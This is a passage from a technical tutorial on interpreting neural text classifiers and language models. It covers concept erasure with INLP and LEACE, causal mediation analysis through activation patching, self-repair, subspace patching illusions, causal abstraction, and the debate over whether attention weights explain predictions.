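where c lists the covariance of each activation with the concept, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and μ is their mean.

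Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, (g + u, u). Half the texts are about women, with g = 1, and half are about men, with g = −1, while u is unrelated to gender and averages zero. A text about a woman with u = 2 has the representation (3, 2). Setting the first number to its average gives (0, 2), which erases gender but also removes the copy of u in that number. The LEACE formula subtracts only g from the first number, giving (2, 2).

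### Measuring the damage

Amnesic probing compares how much performance drops after erasing a property with how much it drops after removing the same number of random directions. If random removal does as much damage, the experiment provides no evidence that the model used the property. Elazar and colleagues also added a selectivity control, which gives the correct value of the property back to the network as an extra input and retrains the layer that follows. If performance does not recover, the erasure also destroyed something else.

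INLP often fails the comparison with random directions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments on BERT, whose word accuracy before any erasure was 94.1%.

| Property erased | INLP | Random directions, as many as INLP | LEACE | Random directions, as many as LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
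| Grammatical relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

For two of the three properties, removing random directions did more damage than INLP did. The original fall to 12.3% for fine parts of speech therefore greatly overstated how much BERT depends on them. With LEACE, the loss was 23 points. LEACE also did better on the selectivity control, where accuracy for grammatical relations recovered to 96.6%, compared with 87.1% after INLP.

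However, LEACE's random control is easier to beat, because LEACE removes at most 45 of the 768 directions here, and that many random directions are unlikely to contain much that matters. Removing the same number of directions that encode an unrelated property would be a harder test.

The choice of method can also change the conclusion about where a network uses a property. Belrose and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from one layer of BERT at a time. The damage was greatest at layer 6 when they used INLP, which removed 360 dimensions, and at layer 11 when they used LEACE, which removed 17.

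### Replacing a value instead of deleting it

Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, change a concept from one value to another. They split each representation into a small part h∥, which contains all the directions that covary with the concept, and the remainder h⊥. To set the concept to z, they keep h⊥ and predict a new h∥ from it:

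h∥(z) = W_z h⊥ + b_z.

They fit W_z and b_z by linear regression on texts whose concept value really is z. In the two-number example, the first number is always the second minus 1 for men, so the regression turns (3, 2) into (1, 2), the representation of a man with the same u. *MidSteer* (2026) describes another way to switch a two-valued concept, by reversing the sign of its covariance with the activations. In the example, this means subtracting 2g, which gives the same result.

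Real representations do not fit the regression perfectly, so the method returns the average h∥ of texts that have value z and the same h⊥. Lemberger and Saillenfest show that this average equals the expected counterfactual in a structural causal model where the activations follow a normal distribution and the concept does not affect h⊥.

They tested the method on EEEC+, which extends Feder and colleagues' mood sentences to 40,000 examples and three racial groups instead of two. In the aggressive version for gender, 80% of the joyful sentences and 20% of the others are about women. They kept BERT frozen and predicted the mood with a logistic regression on its activations. The effects below are half the sum of the absolute changes in probability.

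| Concept | Training data | True effect | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Balanced | 0.159 | 0.013 |
| Gender | Aggressive | 0.225 | 0.280 |
| Race | Balanced | 0.161 | 0.020 |
| Race | Aggressive | 0.192 | 0.211 |

The estimates are reasonable for the classifiers trained on biased data and far too low for the others. A likely reason for the low estimates is that replacing "Heidi" with "Hugh" changes more than gender. Each name may shift the output a little, and these shifts add up instead of cancelling because the effects are measured as absolute values. The regression predicts the representation of an average man, so its estimates leave out these individual shifts. An investigator could check this by replacing "Heidi" with "Claire". If that changes the output about as much as "Hugh" does, most of the 0.159 comes from the names themselves, and the estimate near zero is a better measure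 of the effect of gender.

Changing a concept's value can also show which people a classifier treats differently. Lemberger and Saillenfest switched the gender in the representations of online biographies. Of the male interior designers whose profession the classifier got right after the switch, it had called 38% architects before the switch.

### Checking what the edit did

Erasing gender produces the representation of a person with no particular gender, whereas switching gender changes a woman's representation into a man's. In the two-number example, the erased text (2, 2) lies halfway between the woman's (3, 2) and the man's (1, 2). If the output depends linearly on these numbers, erasing gender changes it half as much as switching gender does. Otherwise, the investigator cannot calculate one effect from the other.

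This makes CausaLM's results for gender and race harder to interpret. In that test, the true effects come from switching the concept, while the estimates come from removing it. The two are still close, and for gender the estimates are even larger. Adjectives are a fairer test, because a review can have none. For a concept that is always present in some form, the investigator should replace its value, or at least compute the effects of both replacing and removing it and report any difference.

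A linear erasure method can leave a concept in the activations in a nonlinear form that linear probes cannot detect. Suppose one activation is always 0 in texts about men, and is 1 or −1 equally often in texts about women. Its average is 0 for both groups, so LEACE has nothing to remove, but squaring the activation reveals the gender. Later layers can perform such operations. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers still came within 6 to 13 points of their normal accuracy.

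The investigator should therefore train nonlinear probes on the erased activations and on every later layer. If these probes can still predict the concept, a small effect of erasure is weak evidence that the model ignores it. Belrose and colleagues address this problem with concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at each layer in turn, fitting it to activations already scrubbed at earlier layers. Scrubbing parts of speech from the language model LLaMA 7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. Any remaining nonlinear information about the concept matters less when only a linear layer follows the erasure, because the average logit is then the same for every value of the concept.

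Newer methods also try to erase nonlinear traces of a concept. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train one network to turn a representation into a code that is statistically independent of the concept, and a second to rebuild the representation from the code and the concept's value. Giving the second network a different value produces a representation with the concept changed. On BERT's representations of biographies, they reduced a gender probe's accuracy to about 56%, roughly chance, and could still predict profession with 74% accuracy. At the same level of erasure, the method from *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) predicted profession with 61% accuracy at best. Simai and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the text, which is often untrue.

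**Correlated concepts.** In the earlier restaurant example, the score is 1 + 2 × food + 1 × service, and good service is much more common in reviews that report good food. Suppose a network represents each review by only these two numbers. A linear probe can partly predict food quality from service, so LEACE has to alter both. For a review with good food and good service, it moves food from 1 to 0.5 and service from 1 to 0.7, which lowers the score from 4.0 to 2.7. Setting food to its average and leaving service alone would lower the score only to 3.0. The extra drop of 0.3 comes from the change to service, which is the confounding the investigator wanted to avoid.

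No method can fully erase one of two correlated concepts and leave the other intact, because the second always carries information about the first. Investigators can measure the damage by probing for the control concepts before and after the edit, and can use the selectivity control as a further check. In CausaLM's experiments, probe accuracy on the control concepts fell by 2 to 10 points. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes erasure across a whole dataset from erasure within each class of the task. If an activation is higher for female nurses than for male nurses but lower for female surgeons than for male surgeons, the overall averages for men and women can match while gender remains easy to predict within each profession. Investigators should therefore also run probes on each class separately.

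CausaLM compares two networks with different parameters and separately trained classifiers, so its estimate partly depends on a model that nobody uses. Retraining can change the result substantially, as Belrose and colleagues showed in an experiment with biographies. They measured the gap between men and women in how well a classifier recognised their professions. Erasing gender from BERT's representations reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the profession classifier to the erased representations raised it again to 0.158, probably because the classifier learned to use the remaining gender information.

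To explain an existing classifier, the investigator should edit its activations and leave its parameters unchanged. If retraining is unavoidable, they can also train a control copy for just as long without the forgetting task and compute the same effect measure for it. Feder and colleagues also define this comparison. If the control copy differs from the original by 0.10 and the copy trained to forget the concept differs by 0.12, the concept's measured effect is small.

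## Tracing an effect through the network

**Activation patching** overwrites an activation with the value it takes when the network reads another text, whereas concept erasure uses a value calculated from a formula. If an edit to the text changes the output, patching can show how much of the change passes through one layer, one neuron (a single number in a layer's activations) or one attention head (the part of a layer that computes one set of attention weights and uses them to move information). The definitions of these partial effects come from medical statistics, where the effects are much harder to measure.

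### A drug, a headache and an aspirin

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) describes a drug that gives some patients a headache. These patients take aspirin, which may act on the disease itself or change how well the drug works. The manufacturer is looking for a way to prevent the headaches and wants to know whether the drug would still work without the extra aspirin.

Pearl's **natural direct effect** is the change in a patient's health when they take the drug but take as much aspirin as they would have without the drug. The **natural indirect effect** is the change when they don't take the drug but take as much aspirin as they would have with it. Giving every patient the same dose of aspirin would not measure these effects, because people also take aspirin for other reasons and in different amounts.

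Doctors never see a patient in either situation. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that even a randomised crossover trial, in which each patient is observed both with and without the treatment, cannot separate the direct and indirect effects without special assumptions. Pearl found a formula for estimating both from data. The formula assumes independent errors, meaning that whatever else affects a patient's aspirin use must be unrelated to whatever else affects their recovery (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020, *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*).

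The natural direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing, both effects are zero, yet the patient recovers because of the drug.

### Four runs of the network

For a text classifier, the treatment is an edit that turns a text x into x′. Let M(x) be the value that the mediator takes on x, and let f(x, m) be the output when the network reads x while the investigator holds the mediator at m. The effects are

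total effect = f(x′) − f(x)

natural direct effect = f(x′, M(x)) − f(x)

natural indirect effect on the original text = f(x, M(x′)) − f(x)

natural indirect effect on the edited text = f(x′) − f(x′, M(x)).

Computing them takes four runs, or forward passes:

1. Run the network on the original text and record the output and the mediator's value.
2. Do the same for the edited text.
3. Run the edited text again, but overwrite the mediator with its value from the original text.
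4. Run the original text again, but overwrite the mediator with its value from the edited text.

After each overwrite, the later layers recompute their activations. The first two runs can be reused for every mediator, so testing each of BERT's 144 attention heads takes 290 runs per pair of texts. Gradients can approximate the results with far fewer runs. The two texts' tokens must also line up, or the investigator will copy activations into the wrong positions. Lining them up is easy when one word replaces another, but a freely rewritten review may have a different length. In that case, the investigator can patch only activations that represent the whole text, such as those of BERT's special marker.

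*Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues, 2014) lists the assumptions behind medical studies, most of which are unnecessary for a network. Researchers must have measured the common causes of treatment and outcome, of treatment and mediator, and of mediator and outcome, and the treatment must not affect any common cause of the mediator and the outcome. A network violates the last condition everywhere, because the edit changes the early layers, which affect both the mediator and the output by other routes. But the investigator can record both values of the mediator and insert either one, so there is nothing to estimate from a population.

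### The toy classifier with one word changed

Suppose an investigator changes "Dull but superb." to "Dull but awful.", where "awful" has a strength of 8 and a value of −3. The total strength rises from 10 to 16, which changes every attention weight.

| Position | Weight in the original | Weight after the edit | Value in the original | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.2 | 0.125 | −1 | −1 |
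| but | 0.1 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 |
| superb / awful | 0.2 | 0.5 | +3 | −3 |
| full stop | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0 | 0 |

If the mediator is the set of attention weights, the four runs give these logits:

| Text the network reads | Weights from the original | Weights from the edited text |
|---|---|---|
| Dull but superb. | 2.0 | 6.875 |
| Dull but awful. | −4.0 | −8.125 |

The total effect is −8.125 − 2.0 = −10.125, and the direct effect is −4.0 − 2.0 = −6.0. The indirect effect is 6.875 − 2.0 = +4.875 on the original text, but −8.125 − (−4.0) = −4.125 on the edited text.

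The sign changes because the mediator controls how much attention a position gets, whatever word is there. "Awful" attracts more attention than "superb" did, so the weight of the third position rises by 0.3. That extra weight raises the logit by 5 × 0.3 × 3 = 4.5 if the input word is "superb" and lowers it by 4.5 if the word is "awful". In both cases "dull" loses some weight, which adds 0.375 to the logit.

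The direct effect and the indirect effect on the edited text add up to the total effect because they describe consecutive steps. The output first goes from 2.0 to −4.0 as the word's value changes, then from −4.0 to −8.125 as the weights change. The direct effect and the indirect effect on the original text both start from 2.0, and they add up to only −1.125. The total minus this sum is −9.0, which is the **interaction** between the mediator and everything that bypasses it. It equals 5 × 0.3 × (−6), because the third position's weight rises by 0.3 while its value falls by 6.

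Changing the weights first and the value second gives steps of +4.875 and −15.0 instead. Daniel and colleagues explain that the order determines whether the interaction counts as part of the direct or the indirect effect, and they consider the choice somewhat arbitrary in many contexts. With two mediators, one of which affects the other, there are 24 ways to split the total effect.

The names cause further confusion. Pearl's "natural indirect effect" is the one measured on the original text. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) calls that the "pure indirect effect" and reserves "natural indirect effect" for the one that includes the interaction. A report on a patching experiment should therefore state which text the network was reading and which text supplied the patched value. Reporting both indirect effects takes only one more run, and the difference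 between them measures the interaction.

### The choices that remain

The first choice is which pair of texts to compare. Suppose the investigator had replaced "superb" with "poor", which has a value of −3 but a strength of 2. The attention weights would stay the same, and the whole effect of −6.0 would be direct. That result would not show that attention never affects how this classifier treats negative words.

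Vaidvanathan and colleagues proved that the interaction is at most the product of the change in the mediator, the change in what bypasses it, and the curvature of the later computation. To measure how much the interaction matters in practice, they ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, by each of the two indirect effects and compared the rankings. The correlation between the rankings was 0.996 when the texts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. In a task about people's names, it was 0.919 when the second text swapped the names and 0.509 when it used unrelated names. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was only 0.15. An investigator who used such dissimilar texts and patched in only one direction could easily pick the wrong heads.

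The choice of mediator matters just as much. If the mediator is the attention-weighted sum instead of the weights, the whole effect of −10.125 is indirect, because nothing bypasses the sum. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys the options. Whole layers are few and quick to test, but an effect through a layer explains little about how the model works. Neurons and attention heads are more specific, but people often cannot tell what they represent. Combinations of neurons can match human concepts better, but researchers usually have to train something to find them, and the result may not be faithful to the original network. Mueller and colleagues recommend different criteria for different purposes. An explanation meant for people has to be understandable, while someone who only wants to edit the model may not need to understand the component.

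A mediator can also be a concept in the text. Pearl discusses hiring discrimination, where courts ask whether an employer would have decided differently if only the applicant's sex or race had been different. This is the direct effect of sex or race on the decision, with qualifications as the mediator. To measure it for a CV classifier, an investigator has to change the applicant's sex or race in the CV while keeping the qualifications the same. Patching attention heads would show how the network processes gender but would not answer the court's question.

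The output scale can also change the conclusion. The indirect effect on the edited text is 41% of the total on the logit scale but 2% on the probability scale. The direct effect alone lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.881 to 0.018, and changing the weights lowers it by another 0.018.

### Nurses and pronouns

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) introduced this kind of analysis to research on language processing. It studied language models, mainly versions of GPT-2, rather than classifiers. Its output measure was the probability of a continuation that goes against a gender stereotype, divided by the probability of one that fits it.

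After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. Vig and colleagues defined the total effect as the new ratio divided by the old one, minus 1, which is about 93 here. To find the indirect effect through a neuron, they ran GPT-2 on the nurse sentence with that neuron set to the value it had in the man sentence.

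To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues took sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", changed "she" to "he", and compared the continuations "was screaming" and "was caring". In GPT-2 small, patching 10 of the 144 heads had as large an effect as patching all of them, and the first six heads selected were in layers 4 and 5. This is good evidence that the effect is concentrated, but they selected the heads that increased the effect most, and many of the other 134 reduced it. They had also discarded sentences with a negative total effect, along with the weakest quarter of the rest. This left 87 of 160 sentences and raised the average total effect from 0.115 to 0.249.

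The direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total, which is surprising for a nonlinear network. They would add up exactly if patching a head had the same effect on the original text as on the edited one. Vig and colleagues compared these two effects for every head and sentence, and the best-fitting line had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of 0.00 and accounted for 78% of the variation. Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute this to the small edit, because changing one pronoun changes the activations only a little. On a gender bias task from the same study, however, their two rankings of heads in GPT-2 small had a correlation of only 0.603, so near-additivity is not a general property of the model.

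The effects of separate mediators did not always add up to their joint effect. For attention heads, the sum of the individual effects was within about 11% of the effect of patching all the heads together. For neurons in GPT-2 small, the individual effects added up to 4.0, while patching all the neurons gave 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons amplify each other's effects, but part of the gap may come from measuring effects as proportional changes in a ratio. If ten neurons each independently multiplied the ratio by 1.6, their individual effects would add up to 6, but their joint effect would be 1.6¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 109.

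### An inference classifier and a change in the odds

Taking the logarithm of the ratio removes this problem, because effects that multiply the ratio add on a logarithmic scale. Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*, used such a scale to study six classifiers. The classifiers were versions of DeBERTa and RoBERTa, two successors to BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

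If Mia and Lin laughed, it follows that Mia laughed. If Mia and Lin pushed a rock, it does not follow that Mia pushed a rock, because they may have pushed it together. Linguists call the first kind of verb phrase distributive. Ban and colleagues replaced distributive verb phrases with ambiguous ones and measured the odds that the classifier gives to "does not follow":

y = P(does not follow) / P(follows).

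With y(x, m) for the odds on text x when the mediator has the value m, their effects are

total effect = log[y(x′) / y(x)]

direct effect = log[y(x′, M(x)) / y(x)]

indirect effect = log[y(x′) / y(x′, M(x))].

The direct and indirect effects always add up to the total because Ban and colleagues measured the indirect effect on the edited text, so y(x′, M(x)) cancels in the sum. A two-class classifier's logit is the logarithm of its odds, so the toy classifier's −6.0 and −4.125 are an example of this decomposition. Differences in probability would also add up if paired in this way. The interaction is still present, as part of the indirect effect.

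The predicted labels hardly changed. Five of the classifiers predicted "follows" for all 164 pairs with an ambiguous verb phrase, and the sixth did so for all but one. But the odds of "does not follow" rose by a statistically significant amount in five of the six. The average total effect was 0.856 in DeBERTa-v2-xlarge, which multiplies the odds by about 2.4, and 0.040 in the smallest model, which is indistinguishable from zero.

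Ban and colleagues then patched neurons in four of the classifiers, changing each neuron at every token at once. The largest indirect effects were mostly in the middle layers. In RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-v2-xlarge, patching the top 1% of a layer's neurons was enough to produce the full total effect. One neuron in DeBERTa-v2-xlarge had an indirect effect of 0.67, more than three quarters of the model's average total effect.

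These results show which neurons carry the effect of the edit, but they don't show that those neurons respond to distributivity in particular. "Pushed a rock" is also longer than "laughed", has an object and describes a different event, and a neuron may respond to any of these differences. Comparing "wore a mask" with "pushed a rock" would be a stricter test, since both phrases have an object.

### When other components make up for the loss

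Disabling a component may barely change the output because later components compensate for it, an effect called **self-repair**. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the amount of compensation varies between inputs.

The best-known case is in GPT-2 small. After a sentence such as "When Ann and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to", the model should continue with "Ann". Earlier researchers had identified 26 attention heads mainly responsible for this behaviour, including some that copy the correct name and backups that take over when the main copying heads are disabled. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one, and disabled heads by replacing their activations with those from a text with unrelated names. Disabling one backup head lowered the difference by 0.05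 in the intact model, but by 0.31 once the main copying heads were disabled. Another head harmed the model's performance when the main copying heads were intact but helped it once they were disabled.

Disabling more heads can have a smaller effect. Disabling the 26 heads lowered the difference by 4.75 on average, but disabling all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The other heads push the output towards the correct name when the 26 are intact, but towards the wrong one when the 26 are disabled.

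If self-repair keeps a network's output nearly the same after a head is removed, the small measured effect correctly shows that the output does not depend much on that head alone. The head may still have taken part in the original computation, just as both insults in a comment can matter even if one is enough to flag it. Patching in the other direction can reveal some of these cases. For one copying head, overwriting its activation in the normal text lowered the difference by only 0.294, but copying its normal activation into the text with unrelated names raised it by 2.575.

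To find out which components back each other up, an investigator has to disable them together. Hu and colleagues describe a similar experiment on mice, in which researchers briefly silenced a brain area involved in planning movements. The area's activity quickly recovered when they silenced it in one hemisphere, but when they silenced it in both, it did not recover before the mouse had to move. A network with 144 heads has 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million groups of three, so the investigator needs some idea of which groups to try.

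### Combinations that no text produces

The logit of 6.875 in the worked example comes from running the network on "superb" with the attention weight computed for "awful". That weight is 0.5, which "superb" can never have when the other three tokens are present. The objection about strange inputs therefore also applies to activations, since later layers may react to an unfamiliar combination in ways that never affect ordinary predictions. Hu and colleagues mention a parallel in zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts their singing at once, but permanent damage to the same region causes only a temporary deficit, because the sudden change also disrupts other circuits.

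Patching is better in this respect than the common alternatives of setting an activation to zero, adding random noise or using its average over many texts. A patched value at least occurs on some real text, whereas an average may not occur on any. Mueller and colleagues warn that the choice among these replacements affects which kinds of components researchers find. Patching between texts that differ in only one word reduces the problem, and a control patch also helps. If patching from "Dull but excellent." into "Dull but superb." changes the output almost as much as patching from "Dull but awful.", the effect has little to do with sentiment.

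### Dormant pathways

Patching is more likely to mislead when it changes only a direction, which is a fixed combination of activations, and leaves the rest unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this can produce the expected output through a pathway the network does not normally use.

A version of their argument needs only three activations, (g, 0, g), where g is 1 for a text about a woman and −1 for a text about a man. The output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number encodes gender but isn't used to compute the output. The second is used but is always zero, so only the third carries gender information into the output.

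Suppose an investigator takes a text about a woman, (1, 0, 1), and uses a text about a man to patch the direction that combines the first two numbers equally. The sum of those numbers must fall from 1 to −1, so each falls by 1, giving (0, −1, 1). The output changes from 1 to 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1, exactly the output for a man. The investigator would conclude that the network uses this direction to detect gender, although it uses the third number. The patch changes the output because it moves gender information from the first number, which doesn't affect the output, into the second, which does but is normally zero.

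Patching both numbers completely changes them to (−1, 0) and leaves the output at 1, so the supposed effect disappears. A direction is therefore suspect if patching it has a larger effect than patching the whole component that contains it. In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected that the paper's definition of an illusion also covers explanations that people would consider good, and that the cases found in practice resulted from how its experiments trained and evaluated the directions. These objections don't change the arithmetic, so an investigator who finds a direction by optimisation should test it on new texts and also patch the whole component.

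### From relevance to role

An indirect effect shows that a component affects the output, but not what operation the component performs. Hu and colleagues treat these as separate claims. They recommend stating the proposed operation and deriving predictions from it, including which quantities should stay the same.

A hypothesis may predict which later components an effect passes through. Pearl had already defined effects along particular paths. To measure one in a network, the investigator can give the patched value to one later component and the original value to all the others. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops such experiments. It also reverses the usual test by altering the parts assumed to be unimportant, so that a change in the output shows the hypothesis is incomplete.

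**Causal abstraction** tests a complete hypothesis about how the network works. The investigator writes a simple algorithm, matches its variables to parts of the network, and checks whether intervening on a variable has the same result as intervening on the matching part. In 2020, Geiger and colleagues used such interventions, called interchange interventions, to test BERT on a task about which words entail which others.

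Suppose an algorithm judges pairs of sentences that differ in one noun. It first determines whether the second noun is more general than the first, then reverses the verdict if the sentences are negative. Both of these inferences are valid:

- "She saw a poodle", therefore "She saw a dog".
- "He does not own a dog", therefore "He does not own a poodle".

If the investigator copies the variable "more general" from the first pair into the second, the algorithm outputs "does not follow", because the sentences are still negative. Copying the matching activation should make the network output "does not follow" too, although its output for both original pairs was "follows". A component that stored only the final output would fail this test. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such trials in which the network and the algorithm agree.

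The result depends on how freely the investigator may match variables to activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with unrestricted nonlinear maps and under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can be matched to any algorithm. If the activations still identify the text, a sufficiently powerful map can compute the algorithm's variable itself and then find an activation that produces the required output. In an experiment on the two-name task, such maps reached 100% accuracy even on randomly initialised language models, which cannot do the task.

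Perfect accuracy is therefore weak evidence unless the map is simple. Most studies use linear maps, which is to assume that networks store variables linearly. A network that stores a variable nonlinearly may fail the test even if it follows the algorithm. Mueller and colleagues would also judge an explanation by whether it holds for a wide range of texts and uses only a small part of the network. An untrained copy of the classifier is a useful control. If the same kind of map matches the algorithm to the untrained copy just as well, the agreement comes from the map.

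## When attention weights can serve as an explanation

Attention weights take no extra computation to obtain, because the network computes them every time it processes a text. Each token gets one positive weight, and the weights add up to one. This makes it easy to colour the words of a review by weight and present the picture as an explanation, as many researchers have done. Since 2019, others have disputed whether the words with the highest weights are the ones that drove the prediction.

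### What a weight does

For the toy classifier's review "Dull but superb.", a heatmap of the attention weights would colour the full stop darkest, even though its value is zero and so adds no sentiment to the logit. Because weights cannot be negative, the heatmap would also give "dull" and "superb" the same colour, even though they push the logit in opposite directions.

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out what this means for LIME on a one-layer classifier much like the toy one. For long texts, a word's LIME score is approximately proportional to

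α v − α₀ v₀,

where α is the word's weight, v is what its value adds to the logit per unit of weight, and α₀ and v₀ are the same quantities for the token that replaces the word. If v and v₀ are both zero, the score is zero however large the weight is. The weight is therefore one of two factors in the word's contribution, and a picture of the weights leaves out the other.

The weights still have a large effect on the output. Swapping the weights of the full stop and "superb", so that "superb" gets 0.5 and the full stop 0.2, raises the logit from 2.0 to 5 × (−0.2 + 1.5) = 6.5. The label stays positive, so a test that counts changed labels would find no effect. The probability rises only from 0.88 to just under 1.

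These four weights can be distributed among the tokens in twelve ways. The resulting logits range from −1.0 to 7.0, but the label changes in only one case, when "dull" gets 0.5 and "superb" gets 0.1. Several of the experiments below measured labels or probabilities, so their findings of little or no effect don't rule out changes in the logits.

### Shuffled and adversarial weights

The dispute began with *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019). Most of the classifiers in that paper were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry information from each word to the next. Near the end, these networks apply a single set of attention weights to the activations computed by the recurrent part, called the encoder.

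The first experiment in "Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared the ranking of words by attention weight with rankings by gradient and by leave-one-out deletion. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. A τ of 0.4 means that two rankings put 70% of word pairs in the same order. On seven two-class tasks, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, and between attention and deletion from 0.05 to 0.44. Gradients and deletion generally agreed better with each other than either did with attention.

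Low agreement between rankings does not show which one is wrong, and Jain and Wallace say they do not treat gradients or deletion as the truth. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reports a later objection that agreement is a poor test altogether, because it assumes that one of the methods is nearly ideal.

When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent encoder with one that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients rose to between 0.65 and 0.81. This suggests that the recurrent encoder causes much of the disagreement between the two measures. A recurrent network passes information between words, so the attention weight at a word's position no longer reflects that word alone.

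In their second experiment, Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones while changing the predicted probability by at most 0.01. In one negative film review, the adversarial weights shifted the emphasis from "waste" to "was", but the classifier still gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Shuffling changed that output by a median of 0.006.

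Shuffling the attention weights commonly changed the prediction little. Hospital notes that the network classified as describing diabetes were an exception. For these, shuffling often changed the prediction a lot, probably because a few words are enough to identify the condition.

The change of 0.006 is less striking on the logit scale. If the original probability was exactly 0.01, a change of 0.006 moves the logit up by about 0.5 or down by about 0.9. The same logit shift would move a probability of 0.5 by 0.12 or more.

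The adversarial weights show that many different sets of weights can produce the same output, partly because of arithmetic. In the toy classifier, giving "dull" a weight of 0.65 and "superb" 0.35 produces a logit of 5 × (−0.65 + 1.05) = 2.0, the same as the original. Giving "but" 0.867 and "superb" 0.133 also produces 2.0. One equation cannot determine four weights, let alone the 179 in an average film review. The original weights therefore cannot be inferred from the output, though they may still have affected it.

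### Counting how many weights must go

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set attention weights to zero instead of shuffling them, rescaled the remaining weights to add up to one, and checked whether the label changed. Their classifiers assigned topics to questions or star ratings to reviews, with five or ten possible labels.

Removing the item with the highest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random item did, which counts in favour of attention. But in 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the label. These figures come from networks whose final attention layer weighs whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per text. Even with so few sentences, removing one may leave the label unchanged because, as Serrano and Smith point out, several may each be enough to identify the topic.

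They then removed items one after another, in order of attention weight, until the label changed. For comparison, they ranked the items by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In all 16 networks with an encoder, the gradient ranking changed the label sooner in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. The attention ranking was often better than a random one.

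The toy classifier shows why attention can do badly here. Ranking by weight puts the full stop first, and removing it raises the logit to 4.0, which makes the label harder to change. The gradient of the logit with respect to a weight is five times the token's value, so ranking by gradient puts "superb" first, and removing it lowers the logit to −1.25 and changes the label.

Serrano and Smith also varied the encoder. With recurrent encoders over words, they often had to remove most of the weights before the label changed. With encoders that combine each word only with its near neighbours, they had to remove far fewer, and with no encoder, fewer still. Without an encoder, attention generally ranked the items at least as well as gradients did. These results agree with Jain and Wallace's independent comparison of encoders.

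### The reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but objected to Jain and Wallace's altered weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace made up new weights for each text separately, without showing that any network would produce them.

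Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the tasks needed attention at all by training the same recurrent networks with every attention weight fixed at the same value. On two news tasks, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell by less than 0.01. A classifier that does almost as well without learned attention weights is a poor test of whether those weights explain anything, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both tasks. One of them, separating hockey posts from baseball posts, had produced Jain and Wallace's lowest correlations.

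They next trained eight copies of each network from different random starting points. On short film review sentences, the copies had similar attention weights. On hospital notes for patients without diabetes, the weights already varied considerably between copies, so it is less surprising that an adversary could change them too. This variation matters more for claims about what a type of network learns than for explanations of one trained network, because a trained network has only one set of attention weights per text.

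Their main experiment trained a complete adversarial network to minimise

difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention weights,

where a larger λ rewards more unusual weights. They measured the distance between two sets of weights by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 to 0.693. On full-length film reviews, one adversarial network reached a divergence of 0.615 with an F1 score of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. Wiegreffe and Pinter stress that their adversaries had less freedom than Jain and Wallace's, and that in most tasks more unusual weights made the predictions drift further. Even so, this network shows that a coherent model can make nearly the same predictions with very different weights.

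Finally, they tested whether the weights carry information about the words. They built a simple network that processes each word without its context and combines the results using weights supplied from outside. The table gives this network's F1 scores with four sources of weights, next to those of the recurrent network.

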